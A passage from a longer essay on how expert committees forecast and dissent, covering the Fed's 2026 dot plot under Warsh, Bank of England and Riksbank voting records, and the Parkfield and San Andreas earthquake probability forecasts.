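Kevin Warsh became chairman in May 2026 and declined to submit an interest rate projection at his first meeting, in June. That left 18 projections, or "dots", from 19 policymakers, according to Saphir (2026) in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*. The Fed kept its target range at 3.5–3.75%. Nine of the 18 policymakers who submitted projections expected at least one rise by the end of the year, according to Doing More Today's *June FOMC Meeting* (2026).

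The Fed published a median of 3.8%, which FXStreet's *Fed raises 2026 interest rate forecast to 3.8%, lifts PCE inflation projections* (2026) described as the rate that policymakers now expected. Nobody had projected it. With 18 dots, the median is the average of the ninth and tenth:

(3.625 + 3.875) / 2 = 3.75, which rounds to 3.8.

One of those two dots meant no change and the other meant a rise of a quarter point. Since the Fed sets ranges a quarter point wide, a midpoint of 3.75% was not a likely policy. The median also fell halfway between a hold and a rise in September 2021, when nine of 18 dots showed a rise during 2022.

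Warsh's missing dot would have determined the median. If he had projected no change or a cut, the median of 19 dots would have been 3.625%, and the headline would have been that the Fed expected to hold rates. If he had projected one or more rises, the median would have been 3.875%, and the headline would have been that the Fed expected a rise. The missing twelfth vote on the Cycle 24 panel could have changed that panel's median in much the same way.

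The dots also contained information that the vote did not. Yardeni Research's *FOMC SEP Monitor* lists the June decision as 12–0. That is consistent with the dots, because the vote was about that day's rate, while the dots were about December's and included people without a vote. But the vote alone would have suggested that the committee was united, and the median alone that it was leaning slightly towards a rise.

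The group's median can move quickly. In the same release, the median projection for inflation in 2026 rose to 3.6% in June from 2.7% in March. The March median for the interest rate at the end of the year was 3.4%, which implied one cut.

### The dissents of 2026

The committee's next rate change was closer to the views of members who had opposed a cut. *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in April three regional presidents, Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, objected to wording in the committee's statement that signalled cuts to come. In July, three members dissented in favour of a rise. In September, the committee raised its target range by a quarter point, to 3.75–4%.

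Stephen Miran, a governor, also dissented in April, but in favour of a cut. Because there were dissenters on both sides of the majority, one group was likely to look right in hindsight. Counting only the dissents that proved right would therefore repeat the mistake of picking one solar forecast after the peak.

Treating these votes as forecasts is also a problem because the dissenters belong to the committee that sets the rate. The three members who dissented in July argued for an increase, and two months later enough of their colleagues agreed, perhaps because of the new data and perhaps partly because of the dissenters' argument. Inflation is a fairer test because the committee can't set it by vote, but the dissenters' inflation forecasts are still anonymous.

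In October the committee held the rate by 10 votes to 2. Hammack and Lisa Cook, a governor, wanted another quarter-point rise. Gioino reports that this was the first time since 1992 that a governor and a regional president had dissented on the same side. Warsh told reporters that there was an "overwhelming consensus" that the September rise was starting to work, but added that there were no firm conclusions. Consumer prices rose 3.7% in the year to September.

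The committee's next decision is due on 9 December 2026. RSM's *Market Minute* (2026) forecasts a rise to 4–4.25%. If that happens, the rate will end the year 0.375 points above the June median, and the nine policymakers who projected no rise will have missed by at least half a point. If the committee holds, the median will be off by only 0.125 points, mostly because it fell between two groups of policymakers.

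### Whether to keep the dots

In June, Warsh also began a review of how the Fed works. Its five working groups cover communications, the Fed's balance sheet, economic data, productivity and jobs, and the approach to inflation (Liu and Xu, 2026, *美联储主席宣布将减少议息频次*, Xinhua).

Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, argues that the Fed has forecast badly for some time and that the dot plot is more trouble than it is worth. Mahedy (2026), in *Way Too Early Takes on the October FOMC Meeting*, is scathing about how Warsh has managed the changes but accepts that policymakers had suffered from groupthink and that their published forecasts had begun to constrain them.

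The projections were inaccurate in 2021, but dropping the chart would not improve the Fed's forecasts. The Fed would still have to set rates based on some view of the future, and outsiders would find that view harder to check. Mahedy's complaint is more serious. A policymaker who has projected no rises may be slow to vote for one, and a public record of individual forecasts could discourage committee members from changing their minds when they need to. The evidence for this is mostly impressions, though. Between March and June 2026 the median rate projection moved by almost half a point, from a cut to nearly a rise, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that policymakers felt unable to change their minds.

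The June split is the best argument for keeping the individual dots. If the Fed had published only a median or only its vote, nobody outside the Fed would have known that half of the projections pointed to a rise that came three months later. The median caused the confusion, and the Fed could drop it while still publishing the dots.

As of early December 2026, the Fed does not appear to have announced a decision on the dot plot. It published projections as usual after its September meeting (Federal Reserve, 2026). The main change so far is to the calendar. Warsh announced that one of the eight meetings in 2027 would cover long-term strategy, with no vote on rates, as would two in 2028 (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). Central Banking's *Fed designates October 2027 for its first ‘strategy-only’ meeting* (2026) adds that the last rate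 decision of 2027 will move to November and that the committee will not meet in December. The Fed currently releases its fourth set of projections each year after the December meeting, so in 2027 it will have to move or drop that release.

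## The Bank of England and the Riksbank: majority forecasts and published dissent

The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, publishes one inflation forecast for its whole rate-setting committee and a list of who voted for which interest rate, whereas the Fed publishes individual forecasts without names. The public has always known which members of the Bank's committee disagreed with a rate decision, but until November 2025 it was much harder to tell who disagreed with the forecast.

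Researchers have found that minority votes at the Bank help to predict the next change in interest rates. Between September 2025 and September 2026, they correctly predicted it in about half the cases where at least three of the nine members dissented. It is harder to judge whether the minorities were right about the economy, because a war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices in 2026 and made the arguments on both sides out of date. Sweden is a clearer case, where a persistent dissenter at the central bank, the Riksbank, was more accurate than the majority.

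### One forecast and nine votes

The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) consists of the governor, three deputy governors, the chief economist and four outsiders chosen by the finance minister. Each member has one vote on Bank Rate, the Bank's main interest rate, and can be called before Parliament to explain their vote. The committee meets eight times a year and publishes a forecast every quarter.

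The Bank has long described this forecast as the committee's "best collective judgement". Bernanke (2024) notes in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* that nobody has defined the phrase. It suggests that all the members, or perhaps only a majority, are comfortable with the forecast's broad outlines. Staff write the first draft, then work on it with the committee over several weeks.

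The forecast gives the most likely value, or mode, of inflation, growth and unemployment over the next three years. The Bank drew the uncertainty around it as a fan chart, with shaded bands that widen further into the future. The mode can differ from the median and the mean. If inflation will most likely be 2%, but 4% is much more likely than 0%, the mode is 2% and the mean is higher. Even if the committee judged these risks perfectly, inflation would on average be above its central forecast, so anyone scoring the forecast has to evaluate the whole fan.

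The forecast also rests on assumptions that the members may not share. It normally assumes that Bank Rate will follow the path financial markets expect. If the members think the markets are wrong, they are publishing an inflation forecast for a policy they don't intend to carry out. Each Fed policymaker, by contrast, bases his or her forecast on the policy he or she prefers.

### The Bernanke review

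In July 2023, after the worst inflation in decades, the Bank's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Fed, to review its forecasting. Bernanke conducted about 60 interviews, attended the meetings where the committee settled its forecast and vote, and compared the Bank with six other central banks.

The review found that the Bank's forecasts had become much worse, but that those of other central banks and outside forecasters in the UK had worsened by a similar amount. Bernanke concluded that unusually large errors were probably inevitable. A formal evaluation in *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks. No other forecasting institution stands out as having avoided the Bank's errors.

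Bernanke was harsher about how the Bank made its forecasts. Some of the software was out of date, the main economic model had significant shortcomings, and staff were too busy producing the next forecast to fix either. They tended to start from the previous forecast and adjust it slightly, and they used judgement to cover up problems in the models. Bernanke warned that these habits could make the Bank slower to notice that the economy had changed.

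The review also found that the Bank relied too heavily on its central forecast when explaining its decisions. Bernanke wanted the committee to publish alternative scenarios beside it, showing, for example, what would happen if energy prices rose or wages responded more strongly to inflation. He recommended abolishing the fan charts, which he thought had weak conceptual foundations and attracted little public attention. He suggested replacing them with a discussion of the risks, possibly with a record of the Bank's past forecast errors.

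That last recommendation would make the forecasts harder to evaluate. Anyone can check a fan chart's coverage or give it a log score because it attaches probabilities to outcomes, but a scenario usually has no probability attached, and no outcome can prove it wrong. Publishing past forecast errors, as the Fed does with its historical margins, would partly make up for this.

Bernanke left open whether the committee should replace the markets' interest rate path with its own, based either on a collective judgement or on members' individual views, an approach closer to the Fed's dot plot. He thought the change too consequential to recommend without further deliberation. The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 of his recommendations.

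### A paragraph from each member

The Bank made the main changes to what it publishes in November 2025. In *Monetary Policy Press Conference*, Bailey (2025), the Bank's governor, presented them as a response to the review. The minutes now include a paragraph from each named member explaining their vote. The quarterly report sets out detailed scenarios beside the central projection and illustrates how interest rates might respond in each. Bailey added that he and his colleagues were at the press conference to explain the collective decision, not their own paragraphs.

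In the first set of paragraphs, members differed in how far they accepted their "collective" forecast. The November report had one scenario in which inflation proved more persistent than in the central projection and another in which weak consumer spending brought it down faster. In the minutes of that meeting, the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025), Catherine Mann wrote that "the inflation persistence scenario is my central case." Alan Taylor wrote, "I disagree with the central projection and my own outlook is weaker." Dave Ramsden put weight on the central projection and thought the risks around it broadly balanced. Bailey thought the weak-spending scenario more likely than the persistence scenario.

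Two members therefore rejected the central projection from opposite sides, which nobody could have learned from the projection alone. But none of the nine gave a probability for either scenario or an inflation figure of their own, so a reader can't build a pooled distribution from what they wrote. A reader can only sort them into camps, with roughly four more worried about persistent inflation and five leaning the other way. The Bank now publishes members' names and reasons but not their individual forecasts, while the Fed publishes individual forecasts anonymously and without reasons.

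### How well do minority votes predict the next decision?

Economists had been using the Bank's votes as forecasts for two decades before the reform. Gerlach-Kristen (2004), in *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?*, showed that they help to predict the next changes in Bank Rate, even after allowing for what financial markets already expected. The measure is the skew, which is the average rate that members voted for minus the rate the committee set. In November 2025 five members voted to keep the rate at 4% and four voted for 3.75%, so the skew was

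(5 × 4.00 + 4 × 3.75) / 9 − 4.00 = −0.11.

A negative skew means that the minority wanted a lower rate, and it should make a cut more likely.

Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal (2012), in *Central Banks' Voting Records and Future Policy*, applied the same measure to the UK, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland, using data up to 2008 or 2009. Their model estimates the chance of each possible rate change at the next meeting from the skew, the last rate change and the gap between longer and shorter market interest rates, a proxy for market expectations. The skew was statistically significant in all five countries. In Poland, adding it raised the pseudo R-squared, a measure of the model's fit, from 0.23 to 0.33.

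They also used a test that is easier to interpret. They took the meetings at which rates stayed the same but at least a quarter of the members wanted a change, and counted how often the committee moved in that direction at its next meeting.

| Country | Meetings with at least one dissent | Correct signals |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 19% | 80% |
| Czech Republic | 46% | 71% |
| Hungary | 70% | 67% |
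| Poland | 46% | 64% |
| United Kingdom | 59% | 54% |

Horváth and colleagues treat anything above 50% as more signal than noise. That benchmark is too demanding, because committees leave rates alone at most meetings. If a rate rise normally follows one meeting in six, for example, then a vote that is followed by a rise 54% of the time is very informative. The Swedish figure is less impressive than it looks, because only about 17 of the 90 Swedish meetings in the data had any dissent, and fewer still would have met the conditions of the test.

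Dissent from a single member was much less informative. A lone dissenter may simply always prefer higher or lower rates, and anyone who always votes for the next cut will repeatedly be proved right while a central bank is cutting.

Publicity doesn't explain the results. Poland released its votes only after the following meeting, so neither the markets nor the press could have pushed the committee towards the minority's view, yet the skew still predicted the next move. For several years the Czech central bank published the vote count without names, and the count was informative too. Horváth and colleagues conclude that a central bank worried about outside pressure on its members could withhold the names and still give the public most of the benefit. That worry has some basis, since a study they cite by Meade and Stasavage found that Fed policymakers became less willing to voice dissent once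 the Fed decided to publish full transcripts.

El-Shagi and Jung (2015), in *Has the publication of minutes helped markets to predict the monetary policy*, studied the Bank of England's meetings from 1998 to 2014. They found that the minutes and votes helped markets predict the next decision, but traders did not use them to revise their expectations for three months ahead or longer.

### Ten meetings in 2025 and 2026

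The Bank's recent votes allow a small test on data that none of these researchers had. The table covers every meeting from September 2025 to November 2026. The September 2026 vote is from Xinhua's *Bank of England maintains benchmark interest rate at 3.75 pct* (2026), and the others are from the Bank's summaries and minutes.

| Meeting | Decision | Vote | The minority wanted | Next meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
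| September 2025 | hold at 4% | 7–2 | a cut | hold |
| November 2025 | hold at 4% | 5–4 | a cut | cut |
| December 2025 | cut to 3.75% | 5–4 | a hold | hold |
| February 2026 | hold | 5–4 | a cut | hold |
| March 2026 | hold | 9–0 | – | hold |
| April 2026 | hold | 8–1 | a rise | hold |
| June 2026 | hold | 7–2 | a rise | hold |
| July 2026 | hold | 6–3 | a rise | hold |
| September 2026 | hold | 6–3 | a rise | rise |
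| November 2026 | rise to 4% | 8–1 | a larger rise | not yet known |

Four of these meetings, in November 2025 and February, July and September 2026, meet Horváth and colleagues' conditions. After two of the four, the committee made the minority's preferred move at its next meeting, which is close to the 54% they found for the UK. The committee did not change the rate after any of the other five meetings for which the next decision is known. Both changes therefore followed a large minority vote in the same direction, which would happen about one time in six if the changes had fallen at random. This only mildly supports the earlier research.

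Readers could learn more from the members' paragraphs than from the vote counts. In November 2025 Bailey voted to hold but wrote that he expected further cuts if inflation kept easing, and that he preferred to wait for the data due before the end of the year. The Irish Times' *Bank of England holds interest rates at 4%* (2025) reported that the vote had laid the groundwork for a December cut. Inflation then fell from 3.8% to 3.2%. The Bank of England's December *Monetary Policy Summary and minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee meeting* (2025) shows that Bailey switched to voting for a cut and the other eight members voted as before. By then markets already expected the cut.

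July and September 2026 are an even better comparison, because the votes and the skew (0.08) were identical. Of the six who voted to hold in July, Swati Dhingra called a rise "disproportionate", and Taylor still expected to resume cutting once the geopolitical uncertainty cleared. In September, four of the six signalled that the case for a rise was growing, according to ActionForex's *BoE Held Rates on 6-3 Vote* (2026). The next decision after July was another hold, and the next after September was a rise.

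Popowicz (2026), in *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*, describes support for a rise as moving from 3–6 to 8–1 at the November 2026 vote. The one dissenter wanted to raise the rate to 4.25%, so all nine members had voted for a rise, compared with three seven weeks earlier.

### Predicting the vote and predicting the economy

A dissenter who predicts the committee's next move may still be wrong about inflation, and one who is right about inflation may fail to predict the next move. February 2026 is the clearest example of the second case. Four members wanted a cut, and Bailey said afterwards that 50/50 was roughly appropriate as the odds of a cut in March. Davis (2026), in *BOE Review*, noted that Mann, as well as Bailey, now seemed ready to change sides. Then war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel. By the March meeting oil cost more than $100 a barrel,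 about 60% more than in February, and the committee voted unanimously to hold.

The February minority's votes did not predict the March vote. But Sarah Breeden, one of the four, wrote in the March minutes, *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (Bank of England, 2026), that without the war she would have expected to vote for a cut again, because inflation had been easing much as she thought it would. The later data mostly support her. In February the Bank had expected inflation of 2.1% in the second quarter. The June figure was 2.6%, and motor fuel accounted for 0.6 points of it. The forecast of the domestic economy was roughly right, but the assumption about energy prices was wrong. Bernanke recommended that the Bank separate its errors in this way.

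The four who opposed the December 2025 cut had the opposite experience. They wanted to keep Bank Rate at 4% because they feared that years of high inflation had permanently changed how firms and workers set prices and wages. Bank Rate was back at 4% eleven months later, so they would get credit if only the interest rate were scored. But the return to 4% is poor evidence for their theory, because inflation had kept falling until the middle of 2026 and the Bank explained the November rise mainly by energy prices. The theory may still turn out to be right, since the Bank also reported that wage growth and services inflation had stopped falling.

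None of the nine members had warned of an energy shock in their November 2025 paragraphs. Taylor, who wanted a cut, had written that the upside risks to inflation would need new developments to materialise, and a very large one came about four months later. Bailey had forecast on the committee's behalf that inflation would fall to close to 3% early in 2026 and then gradually return to 2%. Inflation was 3.0% in January but had risen to 3.5% by September. The split between majority and minority doesn't help explain why the forecast missed that rise.

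Some members voted for a rise as insurance rather than as a forecast of inflation. Three made this argument in the July 2026 minutes, *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (Bank of England, 2026), which have the same title as the March minutes. They reasoned that preparing for a strong response from wages and prices that never came would do modest damage, because the committee could reverse course, while failing to prepare for one that did come would do more. Megan Greene, one of the three, wrote that it was very uncertain which projection or scenario was the most likely. A member could fully believe the central projection and still vote for a rise as insurance.

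The July minority was two meetings ahead of the committee on the interest rate, but nobody can judge before 2027 whether the insurance it wanted was needed. The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) forecasts inflation of around 5% by the middle of 2027 but finds only limited evidence so far that higher energy costs have spread to other prices and wages.

### Sweden's long dissent

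The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, publishes a projection of its own interest rate, which makes it easier to separate a forecast from a vote. A dissenting board member can reject the whole projected path, explain why it will produce the wrong inflation rate, and propose a different path.

Lars Svensson, an academic economist who was a deputy governor from 2007 to 2013, dissented repeatedly, often with fellow board member Karolina Ekholm. He argued that the majority's interest rate path was too high and would leave inflation below the 2% target and unemployment higher than necessary. The majority raised the rate from 0.25% in the middle of 2010 to 2% a year later. Inflation was about zero in 2013, and the Riksbank cut its rate to zero in October 2014.

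Svensson came closer than the majority on both inflation and interest rates. This case is also easier to judge than the British ones, because the majority's inflation forecast assumed its own rate path and the majority followed that path for about a year, so the forecast can be tested almost directly. Svensson's claim about what would have happened on a lower path can't be, because the Riksbank never tried one in those years. Svensson left the board more than a year before the rate reached zero, so personal persuasion is a less likely explanation for the final cuts than if he had still been on the board.

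The outcome doesn't settle whether the majority's policy was a mistake. A board may accept low inflation for a time because it is more worried about something else, such as excessive borrowing, and a score based on inflation would count that choice as an error. Svensson is also famous partly because later events supported him, so we can't infer from his case how often persistent dissenters at central banks are right. Horváth and colleagues' Swedish figure of 80% doesn't help, since it measures only whether the board moved at its next meeting, and their data stop in early 2009, before this dispute began.

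## Official earthquake forecasts in California and Japan

Unlike a central bank, an earthquake panel can't bring about the event it forecasts, and it may have to wait decades for a result. In 1985 two American review councils endorsed a forecast that a moderate earthquake would strike Parkfield, California, before 1993, but the earthquake came in 2004. In 1988 a working group gave 30-year probabilities for earthquakes on the San Andreas fault system, and that period ended in January 2018. The Japanese government put the chance of a huge earthquake in the Nankai Trough at about 80% until September 2025, when it revised that estimate and published a second one of 20 to 50% alongside it.

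In all three cases, the experts had more than one defensible answer from the start. A footnote already gave less alarming figures for Parkfield, and an explanatory text did so for Japan.

### Parkfield and the earthquake of 1934

Parkfield is a small settlement on the San Andreas fault, about halfway between San Francisco and Los Angeles. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The gaps were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, with a mean of 21.8 and a standard deviation of about 7.

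From that record Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, forecast the next earthquake to within about five years. Both worked for the US Geological Survey (USGS). Their argument had four steps:

1. The Earth's plates load the fault at a constant rate, and the fault fails when the stress reaches a fixed limit. Each earthquake releases the same amount of stress, so earthquakes should be evenly spaced. An earthquake may come early if something triggers it, but it can't come late.
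2. The 1934 earthquake was about ten years early. A shock of magnitude 5 had struck 55 hours before it, and Bakun and Lindh suggested that this shock set off the main earthquake before the stress had reached its limit. They left 1934 out of the calculation but kept its place in the sequence, so the 44 years from 1922 to 1966 counted as two normal gaps of 22.
3. They fitted a straight line to the other five dates: date = 1836.2 + 21.7 × I, where I is the earthquake's number in the sequence. For the seventh earthquake this gives 1988.
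4. All five dates lie within about a year and a half of the line. From this scatter they calculated a 95% interval of 1988.0 ± 5.2 years, which ended in early 1993.

The narrow margin came almost entirely from the second step. Fitting the same line to all six dates gives a forecast of 1983 ± 17. If the next gap is drawn from the same distribution as the previous five, its 95% range is about 22 years either way, and the earthquake could have come at any time up to 2010.

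In a note at the end of the paper, Bakun and Lindh called the significance of their interval "extremely limited" because it rested on so few earthquakes. They also gave two other probabilities for an earthquake by the spring of 1993. A more general method of calculating long-term probabilities gave 67%, and assuming that earthquakes strike at random at the average rate gave 31%.

### An endorsement without dissent

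The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, which advises the director of the USGS, reviewed a draft of the forecast in November 1984. Shearer (1985), in *Minutes of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, records that the members endorsed its general aspects by consensus, with a date of 1988 ± 4 years. There is no dissent in the minutes, and no discussion of whether to leave out the 1934 earthquake.

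Much of the discussion was about what a forecast could achieve. One member saw benefits for public education, and another wanted the council to use Parkfield as a dry run for a formal warning. Council member Thomas McEvilly, who had helped to produce the Parkfield research, had warned earlier in the meeting that the council risked a conflict of interest if it reviewed predictions it had guided. Keiiti Aki had suggested that the council hear a prosecution and a defence for each prediction and act as the jury, but the agreed list of points on the council's role did not include this.

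In April 1985 the USGS announced that the national council and its Californian counterpart had both accepted the forecast. Its press release, *Studies Forecasting Moderate Earthquake Near Parkfield, Calif. Receive Official Endorsement* (1985), put the chance of an earthquake between 1985 and 1993 at "over 90 percent". It did not mention the 67% or the 31%. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (1993), the councils had never approved an earthquake prediction before.

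California and the USGS each contributed $1 million to start installing instruments throughout the area. They issued two alerts at the highest level, in October 1992 and November 1993. Each alert meant a 37% chance of the expected earthquake within 72 hours, but no such earthquake occurred in either period.

### The objections

James Savage, a USGS geophysicist, criticized the forecast before its window closed. In *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* (Savage, 1991), he called the explanation of the 1934 earthquake ad hoc and argued that a less contrived forecast would have given about 60 ± 20% for 1985 to 1993. In *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (Savage, 1993), he pointed out that Bakun and Lindh's interval split a 5% chance of error between the earthquake coming too early and too late, although by 1985 it was known not to have come early.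 Putting the whole 5% on the late side would have brought the deadline forward to October 1991.

As the forecast window closed, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that Steven Ward of the University of California, Santa Cruz, thought the chance of an earthquake between 1985 and the end of 1992 had been only 32%. He warned that with fewer than about ten events, "things tend to look more periodic than they really are."

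The table gives each forecast's log score, given that no such earthquake happened by early 1993.

| Forecast | Published | Chance of an earthquake in the window | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakun and Lindh, main text | 1985 | 95% | −3.0 |
| USGS press release | 1985 | over 90% | below −2.3 |
| Bakun and Lindh, note, general method | 1985 | 67% | −1.1 |
| Bakun and Lindh, note, random earthquakes | 1985 | 31% | −0.4 |
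| Savage | 1991 | 60% | −0.9 |
| Ward | 1992 | 32% | −0.4 |

Savage and Ward had the advantage of publishing after most of the window had passed without an earthquake. The fair comparison is among the 1985 figures, and the two that appeared only in the note did better than the one that reached the public.

In *Statistical Aspects of Parkfield Earthquake Sequence and Parkfield Prediction Experiment* (1997), Yan Kagan, a geophysicist at the University of California, Los Angeles, questioned whether Parkfield's earthquakes were regular at all. He argued that scientists had picked Parkfield out of the available earthquake catalogues because it looked regular. Even if earthquakes strike at random, anyone who searches enough places will find one with a fairly even sequence. Choosing a solar forecaster after the peak introduces the same selection bias. Kagan could not decisively reject random timing,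 which would put the yearly chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more near Parkfield below 1%.

The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council had meanwhile asked a working group to review the Parkfield forecast. The group's report, *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond* (1994), concluded that the forecast should have included the probability that its model was wrong, as well as the uncertainty in fitting the data to the model. The model required the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes to be identical, but later measurements had shown that they were not. The group noted that recent estimates of the earthquake's probability clustered around 10% a year.

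### September 2004

The magnitude 6.0 earthquake came on 28 September 2004, almost 17 years after Bakun and Lindh's central date and more than three times their margin. The 38-year gap since 1966 was about 2.3 standard deviations longer than the average earlier gap.

The forecast was right about the place and the size. But the CISN, California's seismic network, notes that the fault broke from southeast to northwest, opposite to the 1922, 1934 and 1966 earthquakes, and that there was no foreshock. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake* (Harris and Arrowsmith, 2006) reports that the dense network of instruments recorded no precursor that stood out from the noise. *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (2005), with Bakun himself as lead author, concluded that reliable short-term prediction "still is not achievable".

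The earthquake also counted against the time-predictable model, a widely used theory in which a fault always fails at the same stress, so the slip in one earthquake determines the wait until the next. A larger slip releases more stress, which takes longer to rebuild. Harris and Arrowsmith report that the fault at Parkfield had made up its 1966 slip long before 2004. The converse theory, in which a longer wait produces a larger earthquake, also failed, because 38 years of loading should have produced an earthquake larger than magnitude 6.0.

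Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, deny that the forecast was merely late. They argue that the 2004 earthquake differed in character from the predicted one, that the prediction was too vague to test properly, and that a simple model of random earthquakes would have led people to expect such an event anyway. The last claim is hard to reconcile with Kagan's earlier figure of less than 1% a year, which implies at most about a 7% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake between his 1997 paper and September 2004. The working group's estimate of 10% a year did better, since it implied an average wait of ten years and the actual wait was just under twelve. The critics were right that the 1985 window was far too narrow, but that doesn't mean Parkfield was an ordinary stretch of fault.

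### The 1988 forecast for the San Andreas fault

*Probabilities of Large Earthquakes Occurring in California on the San Andreas Fault* (1988), by the Working Group on California Earthquake Probabilities, gave the first official probabilities for the whole San Andreas system. The group divided the faults into 17 segments and gave each one a probability of a large earthquake between 1988 and 2018, along with a reliability grade from A to E. Only Parkfield had a history of three or more earthquakes. The group had to rely on the time-predictable model for 14 segments.

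The Southern Santa Cruz Mountains segment, south of San Francisco, shows how the calculation worked. The group assumed that the fault had slipped 2.0 metres there in the great earthquake of 1906, and that the plates load it at 16 millimetres a year. Dividing one by the other gives a wait of 125 years. The group put a lognormal curve around that figure, with a spread of 0.43 in the logarithm, to allow for uncertainty. By 1988, 82 years had passed, and by 2018 it would be 112. If F is the chance that an earthquake comes within a given number of years, the probability is

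[F(112) − F(82)] / [1 − F(82)] = (0.40 − 0.16) / 0.84 ≈ 0.3.

The working group gave this 30% estimate its lowest grade, E, meaning it was only slightly more reliable than an estimate that ignored the date of the last earthquake. The group had chosen the 2.0 metres "for illustrative purposes" from the middle of the possible range.

The magnitude 6.9 Loma Prieta earthquake struck this part of the fault on 17 October 1989. The segment had the highest probability of any in the north of the state, so the earthquake looked like a success for the forecast. But Savage pointed out that the same reasoning gave only a 5% chance of a rupture before mid-1993. The formula above gives about 1.5% for the period up to October 1989. The working group's headline figure of 50% for the San Francisco Bay Area did not include this segment. It combined three others with a 20% chance each: 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.5.

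The group also had to settle disputes between geologists. On the Cholame segment, next to Parkfield, Kerry Sieh thought the fault had slipped about 3.5 metres in 1857, which implied a 50% chance of an earthquake by 2018. James Lienkaemper's estimate of 6 metres implied 20%. The group found no firm basis for choosing, so it used the midpoint, 4.75 metres, and got 30%. Nobody had proposed 4.75 metres, just as nobody on the Cycle 24 panel had forecast 113 sunspots. The compromise did less harm here, because the report printed both estimates and because averaging the two probabilities gives 35%, close to the published figure.

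Savage still thought the probabilities for many segments were "virtually meaningless", because the average time between earthquakes was so uncertain. Earlier published estimates for the San Francisco Peninsula segment had ranged from 6% to 95%.

### Why one earthquake barely tests a probability

A single earthquake, such as Loma Prieta, could not show whether the working group's approach was better than a model of random earthquakes. Suppose one forecaster gives a segment a 30% chance of an earthquake and another gives it 20%. If the earthquake happens, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 1.5 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by only 1.14 to 1. These forecasts are close to the real ones for Loma Prieta, since a model of random earthquakes that uses the working group's average time between earthquakes on that segment gives about 20%.

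The 1988 group published enough forecasts for a small test. It calculated the combined probability for three regions twice, once with a model that used the time since the last earthquake and once with a constant-rate model that did not.

| Region | Using time since last earthquake | Constant rate | Forecast earthquake by 2018? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 0.5 | 0.4 | no |
| Southern San Andreas fault | 0.6 | 0.3 | no |
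| San Jacinto fault | 0.5 | 0.4 | no |

If the regions are independent, the group's preferred method gave a 10% chance that all three would stay quiet (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5), and the constant rate gave 25%. If Loma Prieta counts as a success for the Bay Area, the first figure stays at 10% and the second falls to 17%. The constant rate, the simpler method, did better either way, but only by odds of between 1.7 and 2.5 to 1, so thirty years of results are weak evidence that it is better.

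The probabilities for the 17 individual segments add up to about 4.4 expected earthquakes, and two segments broke, Southern Santa Cruz Mountains and Parkfield. If the probabilities were right and the segments independent, the chance of two or fewer breaking was about one in nine. Several of the state's largest earthquakes in those years, including Landers in 1992 and Northridge in 1994, were on faults the forecast didn't cover. The group had warned that it lacked the data to include those faults and that its regional totals were minimum values.

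The introduction to the 1988 report noted that 13 large earthquakes around the Pacific since 1968 had struck in places already identified as seismic gaps, stretches of fault that had gone a long time without breaking. It left out the gaps that had stayed quiet and the large earthquakes that struck elsewhere, which made the method look better. LibreTexts' *The Seismic Gap Theory*, part of an online textbook, describes how Kagan and David Jackson, also at UCLA, checked a 1979 forecast of where gaps should fill against the earthquakes of the following ten years. They found that large earthquakes had not been more likely in the supposedly dangerous gaps, and rejected the theory.

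Seismologists have since run tests in which forecasters register their forecasts in advance. In a five-year trial in California that began in 2006, the best-performing model smoothed the locations of past small earthquakes and did not assume that any fault ruptures at regular intervals. Because the trial counted earthquakes from about magnitude 5 upwards, it mainly tested forecasts of moderate earthquakes and provides little evidence about whether the largest ones recur regularly.

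Jackson and Kagan concluded that the characteristic earthquake model, in which a fault segment repeatedly breaks in much the same way, had failed comprehensive tests but remained in wide use. In 2012 they and Robert Geller, a seismologist at the University of Tokyo, published a mock obituary for the model. Parkfield partly supports them because the expected earthquake did not come on schedule, though the fault later broke in much the same place and with much the same magnitude as before.

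### Logic trees

Later Californian groups tried to reflect more of the disagreement in their forecasts. After the Loma Prieta earthquake, the USGS convened a second Working Group on California Earthquake Probabilities. According to LibreTexts' *The 1990 Probability Forecast*, the group's 1990 forecast gave some weight to the effect of one fault on another and assigned a low probability to the segment that had just broken. A third forecast, for southern California, implied more earthquakes than the historical record contained. The Working Group on California Earthquake Probabilities (1995) suggested that it might have underestimated the largest possible magnitudes, that faults might release strain without earthquakes, or that the period since 1850 might have been unusually quiet.

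A logic tree gives each rival model or estimate a branch and a weight, runs the whole calculation along every branch, and keeps all the results. On the Cholame segment, a tree with one branch for Sieh and one for Lienkaemper, weighted equally, would give 35% and would also show that the answer was either 20% or 50%. The choice matters more where one branch claims near certainty. If the council had given half the weight to Bakun and Lindh's main forecast for Parkfield and half to random earthquakes, it would have announced 63% instead of more than 90%:

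0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.31 = 0.63.

That is close to the figure Savage reached six years later, and it uses only information already in the 1985 paper. It also follows the 1994 review's recommendation, because the weight on the second branch is the probability that the first model is wrong.

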